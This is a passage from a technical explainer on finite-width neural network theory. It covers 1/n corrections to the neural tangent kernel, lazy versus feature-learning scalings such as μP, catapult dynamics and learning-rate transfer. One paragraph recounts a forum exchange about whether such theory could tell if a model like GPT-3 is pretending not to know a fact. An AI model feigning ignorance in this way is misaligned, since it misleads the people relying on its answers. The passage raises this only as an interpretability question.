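An ensemble with an excess kurtosis of 390 consists mostly of networks with very small outputs and a few with enormous ones. Bahri and colleagues show that the squared slope of a ReLU network's output with respect to its input is roughly lognormal, so its logarithm is roughly Gaussian. The logarithm has variance 5L/n, and its mean is 5L/(2n) below the logarithm of the average squared slope. At L/n = 1, the median squared slope is therefore about a twelfth of the average, and the average describes hardly any of the networks in the ensemble.

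How small L/n must be depends on the activation function. For tanh, the corresponding calculation gives a first-order excess kurtosis of about 2L/n in deep networks, compared with 15L/n for ReLU. Roberts and Yaida also use information theory to estimate the best ratio, and show that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raise that ratio.

### How the kernel changes during training

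So far the weights have been random. During training the output follows the same update rule as before. For very small steps, and with eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) as the current error on example i, it becomes

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) × eᵢ.

At infinite width Θ is constant and this equation is enough. At finite width Θ depends on weights that are moving, so it has an equation of its own:

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = Σᵢ Θ₃(x, x′, xᵢ) × eᵢ.

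The new quantity Θ₃ is built from the first and second derivatives of the network, and measures how much training on xᵢ changes the similarity between x and x′. Θ₃ also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a quantity Θ₄ with four inputs, and so on without end. Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari introduced this hierarchy of equations, using arguments at a physicist's level of rigour.

The hierarchy is useful because its later members are small. At the start of training, Θ is of order 1, Θ₃ and Θ₄ are of order 1/n, and everything from Θ₅ on is of order 1/n² or less. To first order in 1/n, we can therefore hold Θ₄ at its starting value and ignore Θ₅ and later members. Bahri and colleagues insert the errors from the frozen-kernel solution, which decay exponentially, into the equation for Θ₃. They use the resulting Θ₃ to find the change in Θ, and then use that change to find the correction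 to the output.

A tiny network shows how the change comes about. Take

f(x) = (1/√n) × (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) × x,

which has two layers of weights and no activation function. Train it on one example, with input 1 and target y. Let λ stand for Θ(1, 1), which is the sum of all the squared weights divided by n. With weights of variance 1, it starts close to 2. Gradient descent with small steps gives

df/dt = λ(y − f) and dλ/dt = (4/n) × f(y − f).

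Dividing one equation by the other shows that λ² − 4f²/n stays constant throughout training. If f starts at 0 and λ at 2, then at the end, when f = y,

λ = 2√(1 + y²/n) ≈ 2 + y²/n.

For n = 100 and y = 3, the exact value is 2.088 and the first-order value is 2.09. For y = 10, they are 2.83 and 3, so the accuracy of the first-order value depends on the size of the targets as well as the width. The kernel grows in both cases, so the network learns faster than it would with a frozen kernel. This fits what Jacot and colleagues saw in their narrower networks.

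*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) gave the first rigorous treatment of the hierarchy. Part of their motivation was an earlier finding that convolutional networks were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than their infinite-width kernels. They prove that the NTK changes at a rate of order 1/n, as experiments had suggested, whereas earlier proofs gave only the weaker bound 1/√n. They also bound the output error from cutting off the hierarchy. The bound is of order 1/n when Θ is held constant and 1/n² when Θ₄ is held constant, in both cases times a factor that grows with training time.

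These theorems require the activation function to be smooth, which excludes ReLU but not smooth approximations to it, and any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent. The proof treats depth as a constant, so it cannot show that the errors grow with L/n. Huang and Yau deduce that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly if the width is at least of order N³, where N is the number of examples, which improves on the previous bound of N⁴. For 60,000 examples, N³ is about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the guarantee does not cover any network that people train on such a dataset, though the approximation may still work well there.

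The calculation also needs a small learning rate. With a frozen kernel, training is stable only at learning rates below about 2/λ, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel. Bahri and colleagues describe how, in wide networks trained somewhat above this limit, the loss rises at first, then the kernel shrinks until the steps are stable again, and training converges. This change in the kernel does not vanish as the width grows, so small corrections to a frozen kernel cannot describe this kind of training. Researchers have observed this behaviour in many architectures and datasets.

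### The corrected formula for the trained network

Let eᵢ now be the error on example i before training, and f₀ the untrained network. Solving the equations up to order 1/n gives the trained network in closed form:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹e + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x) eᵢeⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ(x) eᵢeⱼeₖ.

The first two terms are kernel regression with the network's kernel at the start of training. The other two are the correction. The coefficients A come from Θ₃ and the coefficients B from Θ₄, so both are of order 1/n, and both depend on the eigenvalues of K. The correction adds contributions from pairs and triples of examples, because training on one example can change the kernel's value for two others.

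Roberts and Yaida derive their version for training in discrete steps, then average over the starting weights to get a nearly Gaussian distribution of trained networks. Their solution depends on the learning algorithm. A single large jump to the solution and many small steps of gradient descent end at the same function at infinite width, but at different functions at order 1/n. Roberts and Yaida show that they differ only because the kernel changes.

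We can also read the formula as a regression on features, because kernel regression is equivalent to fitting the targets with a weighted sum of fixed functions of x. There is one such function, or feature, for each weight in the network, and it is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. A network with 784 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output has about 9.8 million weights, and so about 9.8 million features. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights into a hidden neuron and halving all those out of it doesn't change the output, which gives one linear relation between the features for each of the 10,000 hidden neurons. That still leaves almost as many independent features as weights.

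A slope with respect to the weight between two particular neurons need not correspond to anything a person would recognise in the input, so these slopes are not features in the sense used in mechanistic interpretability.

At finite width these slopes move during training. To see the effect, drop the third derivatives and write φ(x) for the list of slopes at the start and ψ(x) for the table of second derivatives. Then

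f(x) = f₀(x) + Δ·φ(x) + ½Δ·ψ(x)Δ = f₀(x) + Δ·[φ(x) + ½ψ(x)Δ].

The slopes start at φ(x) and end at φ(x) + ψ(x)Δ, so the square brackets contain the average of their starting and final values. The trained network is a weighted sum of features that have moved by an amount that depends on Δ, and therefore on the training data.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at zero. At the training input, the slope of the output with respect to the weight is always 1 and the target is 2, so the weight ends at 2. At a test input, the slope starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each unit the weight increases, so it ends at 0.7. The average slope is 0.6, so the test output is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 2 × 0.5 = 1 for a frozen feature. If the target is −2 instead, the slope falls to 0.3, its average is 0.4, and the output is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, compared with −1 for a frozen feature. The correction is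 +0.2 in both cases because it depends on the square of the error, like the terms with coefficients A. Third derivatives make the table ψ(x) shift too. Roberts and Yaida call the entries of this table meta features, and they change more the further the training error falls.

### Conditioning random networks on the data

The expansion also works for the Bayesian approach, which conditions an ensemble of random networks on the training labels. Lee and colleagues used this approach at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida find that it produces representation learning at finite width but not at infinite width.

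The ReLU example shows why. At infinite width the variance S of the output is the same in every network. Learning that the output at some input is 2 therefore tells us nothing about the hidden layers. At finite width S varies, and an unusually large output is evidence that S is large. Choose units in which S averages 1, so that its variance is about 5L/n. To first order, conditioning on an output y changes the average of S to

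1 + ½ × (5L/n) × (y² − 1).

For L/n = 0.01 and y = 2 this is 1.075, so the squared activations in the last hidden layer are on average 7.5% larger among the networks that agree with the label. For y = 0 they are 2.5% smaller.

With a single input, only changes in the overall size of its representation can be seen. With two inputs that are unrelated under the untrained ensemble, labels of the same sign make their representations more alike, and labels of opposite signs make them less alike. The change is again proportional to L/n. This correction may differ from the one for gradient descent.

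### Comparing the corrections with sampled networks

Guillen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2025. Deriving these corrections takes long, error-prone algebra, so they adapted Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use for the same purpose. Each diagram stands for one term in the correction, and drawing rules determine which diagrams belong at each order. They used these rules to derive the first-order correction to the average NTK. Evaluating it for a given network requires solving several coupled layer-to-layer equations, which involve averages over up to four Gaussian variables at once. They believe their program is the first to do this for arbitrary inputs.

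They then sampled multilayer perceptrons with the GeLU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, and averaged the covariance of the fourth layer's preactivations over a million random initialisations and the NTK over 100,000. At widths above about 20, both averages agreed closely with the corrected theory, while the infinite-width values were visibly inaccurate. This is a good result for a first-order correction, although the network was shallow.

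They also proved that for ReLU and similar functions, the average NTK between an input and itself has no finite-width correction, although the average NTK between different inputs does. They checked this with five million random four-layer ReLU networks. Other statistics can still have corrections at a single input, such as the fourth cumulant of the same kind of network, whose correction is 15L/n.

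These measurements all concern untrained networks, so they support the ingredients of the formula for the trained network but do not test the formula itself. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) provides some evidence about training. It studied critical ReLU and tanh networks that predict how strongly atomic nuclei are bound together. One experiment trained four-layer networks with widths from 4 to 1,000 and averaged the results over 100 training runs. The weights in the hidden layers changed little when the ratio of depth to width was small, and changed less in wider networks, as the expansion requires. Some networks failed to train, which the study links to the transition to ratios of about 1. These results support the assumptions behind the expansion and the rough location of its breakdown, but they do not establish how accurate the predicted 1/n correction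 to a trained network's output is.

Guillen and colleagues limit their work to multilayer perceptrons. They see no conceptual obstacle to extending it to other architectures, but the diagram rules would have to change. Some of the pieces needed for transformers already exist. Bahri and colleagues note that the infinite-width Gaussian result covers attention layers, and transformers also use the residual connections that Roberts and Yaida analyse. *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, a forum post that summarises the book, argues that the same methods should work for transformers and any other network with a repeating structure, though this would take a lot of hard work.

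### Using the formula to understand one network

The formula can describe a single network as well as the ensemble. Someone who has a network's starting weights can calculate Θ, Θ₃ and Θ₄ for that network and insert them without averaging. The final weights alone are not enough to evaluate the formula, because every derivative in the expansion is taken at the starting weights. Developers who release a model usually publish only the final weights.

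Given the starting weights, the formula attributes an output to training examples, as kernel regression does. The terms with coefficients A and B also capture, to first order, how each example influenced the features, which a fixed kernel misses. For example, we can use them to find that two training images of dogs together made a third one more similar to the test image.

The corrected formula is hard to use as an explanation because it has so many terms. For the 512 digits in the experiment by Jacot and colleagues, kernel regression explains an output with 512 contributions, which a person could sort and look through. The corrected formula adds about 131,000 contributions from pairs of digits and 22.5 million from triples for each test input. With 60,000 training examples, there are about 36 trillion triples. A computer can find the total without listing them by training the Taylor series,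 cut off after its third-derivative term, in place of the network. But this is itself a training run, and it gives the total without the individual contributions.

Rewriting the sum in terms of features doesn't make it shorter, since there is about one moving feature for every weight. The sum would be readable if a few terms dominated it or if the terms fell into groups with a recognisable meaning. Either may be true for a given network and dataset, but the expansion doesn't imply either. The calculation treats the neurons in a layer as statistically interchangeable at the start, and the 1/n corrections move each one only slightly away from that.

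The theory gives much better support to advice on how to build networks, which engineers can use without knowing what any neuron does. According to *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, most of the predictions in the book are of this kind. They concern how to scale the learning rates for different layers, and for weights and biases, and what ratio of depth to width to choose. For instance, with the wrong learning rates, performance should vary more from one random initialisation to the next.

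The post's title was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had called the matrices inside neural networks opaque. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky and the post's author meant different things by "opaque". Suppose GPT-3 wrongly states that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. The commenter could not see how the theory would help anyone looking at the weights tell whether the model was mistaken or pretending not to know. The post's author conceded that the commenter might be right, but argued that detecting a lie first requires a mathematical definition of lying, and that a theory of how representations form might help supply one.

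## Networks that learn features, where the expansion holds and where it fails

So far we have computed the network's output as a sum over neurons divided by √n, and the expansion in powers of 1/n depends on that choice of divisor. If we divide by n instead, training changes every neuron substantially at any width, and 1/n is no longer a useful expansion parameter.

### Dividing by n instead of √n

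If training has to change the output of the network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons by 1, a shift of about 0.01 in each neuron's term is enough with the divisor √n, as we saw for the infinite-width limit. Dividing by n instead makes the output an average of the terms, so they have to shift by 1 on average. The terms start at a size of about 1, so the neurons have to change substantially.

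The learning rate must also be n times larger for training to take the same number of steps, because each weight's gradient is now about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The tiny two-layer linear network from the previous section, trained on one example with target y, shows the difference exactly. Replace its 1/√n by 1/n, multiply its learning rate by n, and include that extra factor in λ, so that λ starts at 2 as before. Its equations become

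df/dt = λ(y − f) and dλ/dt = 4f(y − f).

The second equation no longer contains the factor 1/n, and λ ends at 2√(1 + y²). For y = 3, that is 6.3 at every width. With the old divisor, λ ended at 2.09 for 100 neurons and would end at 2.0009 for 10,000.

Expanding the new answer gives 2 + y² − y⁴/4 + y⁶/8 − …, which is another form of the square-root series from the first section. It converges only if y is between −1 and 1. For y = 3 the running totals are 2, 11, −9.25 and 81.9, so this tiny network is strongly coupled.

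Theorists call training lazy when a network's internal representations barely change and rich when they change substantially. The parameterisation, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width, determines whether a very wide network's training is lazy or rich.

### Changing only the output multiplier

Laziness doesn't require a wide network. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, took an arbitrary model whose output starts at zero and multiplied it by α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output. If α is large, the slopes hardly change, and the model behaves like its linear approximation, which is kernel regression again. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the model and this approximation is of order 1/α. Dividing a network by √n is an example, since it is the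 same as dividing by n and then multiplying by α = √n.

They tested the effect on VGG-11, a convolutional network, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They raised α in steps from 1 to 10 million, and divided the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. Accuracy dropped significantly as α grew and then levelled off. They then repeated the comparison with much wider networks, giving the lazy and ordinary versions separately tuned learning rates:

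| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, α = 10 million | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, α = 10 million | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two older methods that use fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so the lazy networks did worse than methods that learn no features. But some of the gap has another cause. A linear model with that many weights ought to fit its training data, and these fell far short of doing so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's eigenvalues, which are so unequal that training makes little progress on the slow modes. A linearised network designed to avoid this problem had reached 77.4%, without the artificially varied copies of the images that the networks in the table trained on. Laziness probably lowers accuracy on this dataset by closer to 10 points than 30.

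A smaller experiment compared the two divisors by training networks to imitate one with three hidden neurons and 100 inputs. With 1/√n, the test error rose as the width increased, while with 1/n it stayed close to zero.

### Which scalings learn features

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify all the parameterisations in which each layer's initial weights and learning rate scale as powers of the width n. For each, they calculate an exponent r such that the activations in the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r) over a fixed number of training steps. If r is negative, the activations grow without bound as n increases. If r is 0, they change by an amount that doesn't depend on width, so the infinitely wide network learns features. If r is positive, the change vanishes and the infinitely wide network is a kernel method, as with the 1/√n scaling,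 for which r is ½.

They prove that every stable parameterisation in which the output changes belongs to exactly one of the last two classes. The proof covers multilayer perceptrons with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to Adam and similar optimisers, which adjust the step for each weight separately and are used by most language-model developers.

In the kernel class, pretraining is therefore useless for transfer to a new task, because the features after pretraining are the same as the random ones before it. It also follows that no network of fixed depth becomes "kernel regression plus a few correction terms" as its width goes to infinity. The corrected formula of the previous section describes finite networks that approach a kernel as they widen, and its corrections vanish in that limit.

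The usual way to set up a network, the standard parameterisation, has a single learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu show that it belongs to the kernel class too, and we can see why by counting powers of n in one training step. Each of the n weights into the output changes by about the learning rate η times an activation of size 1, so the output changes by about ηn, and η can't be larger than about 1/n. That limit applies to all layers. In a hidden layer, the error signal has come back through output weights of size 1/√n, and each neuron adds up n changed weights, so its activation changes by

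η × (1/√n) × n = 1/√n.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, starts the output weights at 1/n and gives each layer its own learning rate. For plain gradient descent the scalings are:

| Layer | Initial weights, standard | Learning rate, standard | Initial weights, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

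Under μP, the error signal reaching a hidden layer has size 1/n, so each of a neuron's n incoming weights changes by about 1/n and its activation moves by about 1. This holds in every hidden layer. "Maximal" means that any update larger by a power of n would make the network diverge as n grows. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to dividing the output by n. Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterisation and stayed constant under μP.

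### The 2022 exchange

Roberts and Yaida's book uses the 1/√n scaling, and in 2022 a critic on an online forum argued that this scaling is a bad choice for wide networks and undermines the book's value. In the critic's view, adding neurons ought to improve a network, so if it makes the network stop learning features, the person who set it up has made a mistake. The expansion is accurate near the kernel limit, so it gets more accurate only as the network loses its ability to learn features, which is what makes it interesting or worrying. Networks that work well would be far from that limit, where the calculation needs too many terms to be feasible.

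Roberts and Yaida replied that real networks have finite width, and at finite width both scalings learn features. Many successful networks, from simple perceptrons to GPT-3, have a depth-to-width ratio L/n of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. The error from stopping after the first correction is of order (L/n)², which is 0.0001 to 0.01. A larger ratio has a drawback, since it brings more variation between initialisations. They also said that the 1/√n scaling is close to what practitioners use, and that μP is strongly coupled, so most of the book's tools, including the formula for the trained network, do not work there. Someone who cares about safety might therefore prefer the scaling that can be analysed. They thought experiments should decide which scaling performs better.

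The critic is right that the same quantity measures both the feature learning and the error of the theory, but this is no objection if useful networks learn what they need while that quantity is small. The theory's error estimate is a little optimistic because it leaves out constant factors. In the ReLU example of the previous section, the first correction to the kurtosis was 2% too small at L/n = 0.01 and 23% too small at 0.1.

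### Scalings between the two

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, posted soon after the exchange, connects the two scalings. A number s between 0 and 1 says how much smaller to make the initial output weights, with the learning rates adjusted to match. The 1/√n scaling is s = 0 and μP is s = 1. The amount of feature learning, and also the size of the corrections, is set by

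γ = L / n^(1−s).

For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, γ is 0.01 at s = 0, 0.32 at s = ½ and 10 at s = 1. At s = 1, γ does not depend on width, so widening the network never brings the expansion under control.

For any smaller s, the features freeze if the width grows at fixed depth, as Yang and Hu's theorem requires, but they keep changing if the depth also grows enough to hold γ fixed. A network made four times as wide must then be four times as deep at s = 0 and twice as deep at s = ½. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes fixed depth. Much of the disagreement in the exchange came from the two sides assuming different ways of making a network bigger.

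Yaida showed that the higher corrections shrink as powers of γ only for networks with one hidden layer, and reported no experiments. He doubted that one scaling would be best for every problem.

### Where the first correction fails

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, tested the expansion against trained networks. They use an adjustable parameter, γ₀, which is 0 for a frozen kernel and 1 for a scaling equivalent to μP. In their theory, the first correction to the kernel has a relative size of about γ₀²L. With the 1/√n scaling, γ₀² is 1/n, so the correction matches Roberts and Yaida's L/n.

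They trained a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 100 examples at γ₀ = 1, and compared its loss and internal kernels with several approximations. Neither the frozen kernel nor the first-order correction followed the network's loss curve. All the approximations agreed with the network near γ₀ = 0 and got worse as γ₀ increased. Only a set of equations that does not use the expansion, explained in the next section, was accurate across a wide range of γ₀.

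This confirms that first-order corrections fail in the rich regime, but it doesn't settle the 2022 dispute. The experiment used γ₀²L = 5, which is 50 times the largest ratio that Roberts and Yaida claimed for practical networks. They had already said that the expansion shouldn't be expected to work at such a large ratio.

### The catapult

As the previous section mentioned, a high learning rate can make the expansion fail however small L/n is. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked this out for the same tiny linear network, with the 1/√n scaling and a target of 0. Without any approximation, each step of gradient descent changes the output f and the kernel λ as follows:

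f → f × (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ → λ + (ηf²/n) × (ηλ − 4)

Without the 1/n terms, every step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ, which is the frozen-kernel theory with its limit at ηλ = 2.

For n = 100, λ = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.2, ηλ is 2.4, and the frozen-kernel theory predicts that the size of f grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step. In the real network it goes 1, 1.39, 1.87, 2.40, 2.79, 2.77, 2.16, 1.27, 0.61, and then continues toward zero. While f is large, the second equation pushes λ down. Training becomes stable again once λ is below 2/η = 1.67, and λ ends at about 1.19. The loss rises nearly eightfold before it falls, and the network ends up in a flatter part of the landscape, which is why this is called a catapult.

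In a wider network, f takes more steps to become large enough, roughly in proportion to log n. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows as well and training diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three phases in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss, though the upper limit for ReLU networks was near 12 rather than 4. Accuracy was often best in the catapult range. This is a problem for the reply in the 2022 exchange, which considered only depth and width, because even a network with L/n = 0.01 is outside the expansion if its developers chose a learning rate in the catapult range.

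Networks can also learn features through the catapult. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that large learning rates align the kernel more closely with the target, and that test loss improved while this happened. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that some very simple models, whose kernel is one or two numbers, are exponentially unlikely to leave the lazy regime without a large spike in the loss. The loss of large language models also spikes during pretraining, but according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) it is an open question whether those spikes are catapults.

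### Networks of different widths under μP

If μP has a well-defined infinite-width limit, networks of different widths should all behave like that limit, and so like each other, once they are wide enough. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, measured how wide that is when each network sees fresh data throughout training, or nearly so:

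| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes, with heavily varied images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text, with transformers) | one pass | about 4,000 |

Developers commonly use networks this wide; GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. Wide networks of different widths agreed not only in loss but also in their outputs for the same test image or masked word, which were nearly the same, as were their feature kernels and attention patterns. Networks with the 1/√n scaling did not agree in this way across widths.

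These results favour the critic's view that the rich limit is the better idealisation of a large network. But the experimenters chose to use μP, so the results are weak evidence about networks with other scalings. On ImageNet and text, the narrower networks also fell behind the wider ones as training went on.

If small corrections to the rich limit explained why the narrow networks fell behind, the gap would shrink as 1/n. After long training, the measured gaps fitted power laws very well, but the powers differed between tasks and were far from 1. The rich limit is a better starting point, but an expansion around it therefore also fails, later in training. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so most of it is a systematic effect of narrowness rather than random variation between copies.

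### What language models do in practice

The remark that the 1/√n scaling is close to common practice can be tested by measuring how the best learning rate changes with width. In theory, under the standard parameterisation, it should fall as 1/n, and the features should then freeze. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that for GPT-style language models and for perceptrons on MNIST, it falls much more slowly, commonly at around 1/√n. With that scaling, the best learning rate for a model 16 times as wide is about 4 times smaller, compared with 16 times smaller under the theoretical scaling.

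They checked two possible reasons for the difference and rejected both. Catapults can't account for it, because in the two-layer linear model with standard scaling the learning rate still has to fall as 1/n. The other possibility was that weight changes and activations stop lining up late in training, which would make the powers of n in the calculation wrong. But after about 2,000 batches of transformer training, the alignment still hardly depended on width.

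They attribute this to the loss function. The calculation that gave η ≤ 1/n shows that outputs grow with width at higher learning rates. With squared loss, this destabilizes training, because a larger output means a larger error and a larger next step. Language models use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the outputs to probabilities. A probability is never wrong by more than 1, so the error signal stays bounded however large the outputs get. For perceptrons, Haas and colleagues prove that this allows a range of learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n in which outputs diverge but training is stable. At the upper end of this range, the hidden layers learn features at every width.

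This weakens a premise on each side of the exchange. The critic thought that the early layers of a wide network learn very little in the standard parameterisation, which is true at a learning rate of 1/n but not at the rates people use. Roberts and Yaida thought that the settings used in practice were close to their scaling, which is true of the initial weights but not of the learning rate. A language model in the standard parameterisation learns features more strongly than the expansion assumes, whatever its depth-to-width ratio.

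### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The most useful result of this work is a way to choose learning rates for large models. Under μP, training proceeds in nearly the same way at every width, so the best learning rate should also be nearly the same. Developers can try many learning rates on a small model and use the best one for a model they can afford to train only once. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have checked this on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, and that the first formal proof of transfer, from 2026, covers only linear perceptrons.

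The procedure has limits. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over to longer training without adjustment. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), transfer works mainly early in training, and extending it requires adjusting weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that particle physicists using μP for networks that approximate scattering calculations saw a clear instability when they moved to large networks.

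It is also unclear why the procedure works so well. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that real training breaks some of the assumptions behind μP, for instance by changing the learning rate during training, but that transfer is still good. It points to the embedding layer in particular, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. μP gives this layer a much higher learning rate than the standard parameterisation, and training becomes unstable if the rate is too low.

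One objection is that none of this requires a theory of trained networks. The μP scalings in the table above came from counting powers of n in a single training step, which a student can do on one page for a linear network. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives scalings for width, depth and weight decay from a simple condition on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, without using results about lazy training. It also extends the rules to a type of attention layer that earlier derivations did not cover. Other researchers skip derivations altogether. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the "Step Law", which gives the best learning rate and batch size as power laws in the size of the model and the dataset.

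The objection is mostly right about the rules themselves. Yang and Hu's theorem adds a guarantee that every other stable choice either freezes the features or updates some layer less than it could. Developers can also use it to predict what will happen at widths nobody has tested, where a fitted curve can only extrapolate. But the standard parameterisation shows the risk of relying on such predictions. Theory predicted a learning rate of 1/n, while developers who tuned by trial and error had settled on something closer to 1/√n. Theorists matched that result only with a new calculation that used the right loss function.

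## Equations for features that change during training

Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations include changes in the features from the start, and they stayed accurate where the first-order correction failed. They use width differently from kernel regression. In a very wide network in the rich regime, every neuron changes during training, but there are so many neurons that the statistics of the whole population determine the output.

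### A two-layer network as a population of neurons

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked this out for networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions. Swapping two neurons doesn't change an average, so only the distribution of weights over the neurons matters. With enough neurons, a smooth density can replace the list of weights. It gives the share of neurons whose weights lie in any region. For squared loss, the expected loss is

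E[y²] + 2 × (average of V(w) over neurons) + (average of U(w, w′) over pairs of neurons),

where w stands for all the weights of one neuron. V(w) is minus the average product of the neuron's output and the target, so it is low for neurons that match the target. U(w, w′) is the average product of two neurons' outputs, so it is high for neurons that do the same thing. Gradient descent moves each neuron downhill on V(w) plus the average of U(w, w′) over the population. The neurons therefore behave like gas particles in a landscape of hills and valleys that also push each other away when they are redundant.

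Suppose each neuron has a single weight w and outputs w, and the target is 3. The loss is (3 − average w)², so V(w) = −3w and U(w, w′) = ww′. Every neuron moves at the same speed, 2 × (3 − average w). If the weights start as a bell curve around 0, the curve slides to the right without changing shape and stops when its centre reaches 3. We can compute the trained network's output from the density without knowing any individual neuron's final weight.

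In harder problems the density changes shape. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to tell apart two classes of random points in 40 dimensions. The classes had the same centre but different spreads. The problem looks the same from every direction, so they only had to follow the distribution of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Histograms of these lengths in the trained network closely matched the solution of their equation at several points during training.

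The number of neurons does not appear in the equation, so adding more stops making a difference once there are many more neurons than weights per neuron. The loss is also a convex function of the density, so it has no bad local minima if the density can change in any way. Training can still get stuck, because the density can change only through neurons moving continuously. Mei and colleagues proved that adding noise to the training steps generally removes this problem, and that the number of steps needed does not depend on the width. Their results assume that training never uses the same example twice.

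### A loop for deep networks

A density of neurons is awkward to use in a deeper network because each hidden weight belongs to two neurons in adjacent layers. Bordelon and Pehlevan track kernels instead. A layer's feature kernel is the average, over its neurons, of the product of their activations for two inputs at two times during training. A gradient kernel is the same average for the signals passed back from the output and used to update each neuron. At infinite width, these averages change during training but are the same in every randomly initialized copy of the network.

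The neurons in a layer then become independent draws from one random process, so simulating a representative neuron many times is enough. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) traces this method, dynamical mean-field theory, to physicists' work on spin glasses, which are magnets with random couplings between their parts. In a neural network, the randomness comes from the initial weights.

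The kernels determine how the representative neuron moves, and averages over the neuron determine the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both by going round a loop:

1. Guess all the kernels at all times, for example by freezing them at their starting values.
2. Multiply each layer's feature kernel by the gradient kernel of the layer above, add up the products to get the NTK, and use it to calculate the error on every training example throughout training.
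3. Simulate many representative neurons. Each preactivation has a random part, which comes from the initial weights, and a learned part, which accumulates the errors so far and is proportional to the feature-learning strength γ₀.
4. Average over the simulated neurons to get new kernels.
5. Repeat until the new kernels agree with the ones that went in.

We can work out the equations by hand for the two-layer linear network with the divisor n and a target of 1. Each neuron has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. Training changes u at a rate of error × v, and v at a rate of error × u. The NTK is the average of u² + v² over the neurons, and it starts at 2.

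If the kernel stayed at 2, the error would be e^(−2t), which adds up to 0.5 over the whole of training. This would turn u into 1.13u + 0.52v and v into 1.13v + 0.52u. The average of u² + v² would then be 3.09, so the kernel can't stay at 2. With the growing kernel from this first round, the error decays faster and adds up to only 0.44, which gives a final kernel of 2.81. Further rounds converge to 2.83, which matches the exact answer, 2√(1 + y²). The method doesn't require the change in the kernel to be small.

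The loop takes the targets, the architecture, the learning rule, γ₀ and the similarities between the raw inputs. It returns the kernels of each layer at every pair of times, the distribution of the neurons' preactivations, and the network's predictions throughout training. The simulation step becomes a set of matrix equations if the network has no activation functions, but otherwise it requires sampling neurons numerically.

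Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the equations on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the distributions of preactivations before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. When they varied the width, the agreement became nearly perfect at about 500 neurons. They also trained convolutional networks on two CIFAR-10 classes. The full calculation would have required too much computation for these networks, so they checked only the prediction that networks of different widths behave alike if γ₀ is the same. The loss and the last layer's kernel changed in largely the same way at widths of 250 and 500. A larger γ₀ made the networks train faster and aligned their kernels with the labels sooner.

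For ReLU networks and some others trained with weight decay, the final network is exactly kernel regression with its *final* NTK, apart from a small regularising term. To find this kernel, Vyas and colleagues had to train a network and recompute the NTK, whereas the loop calculates it from the data and architecture.

### What the loop costs

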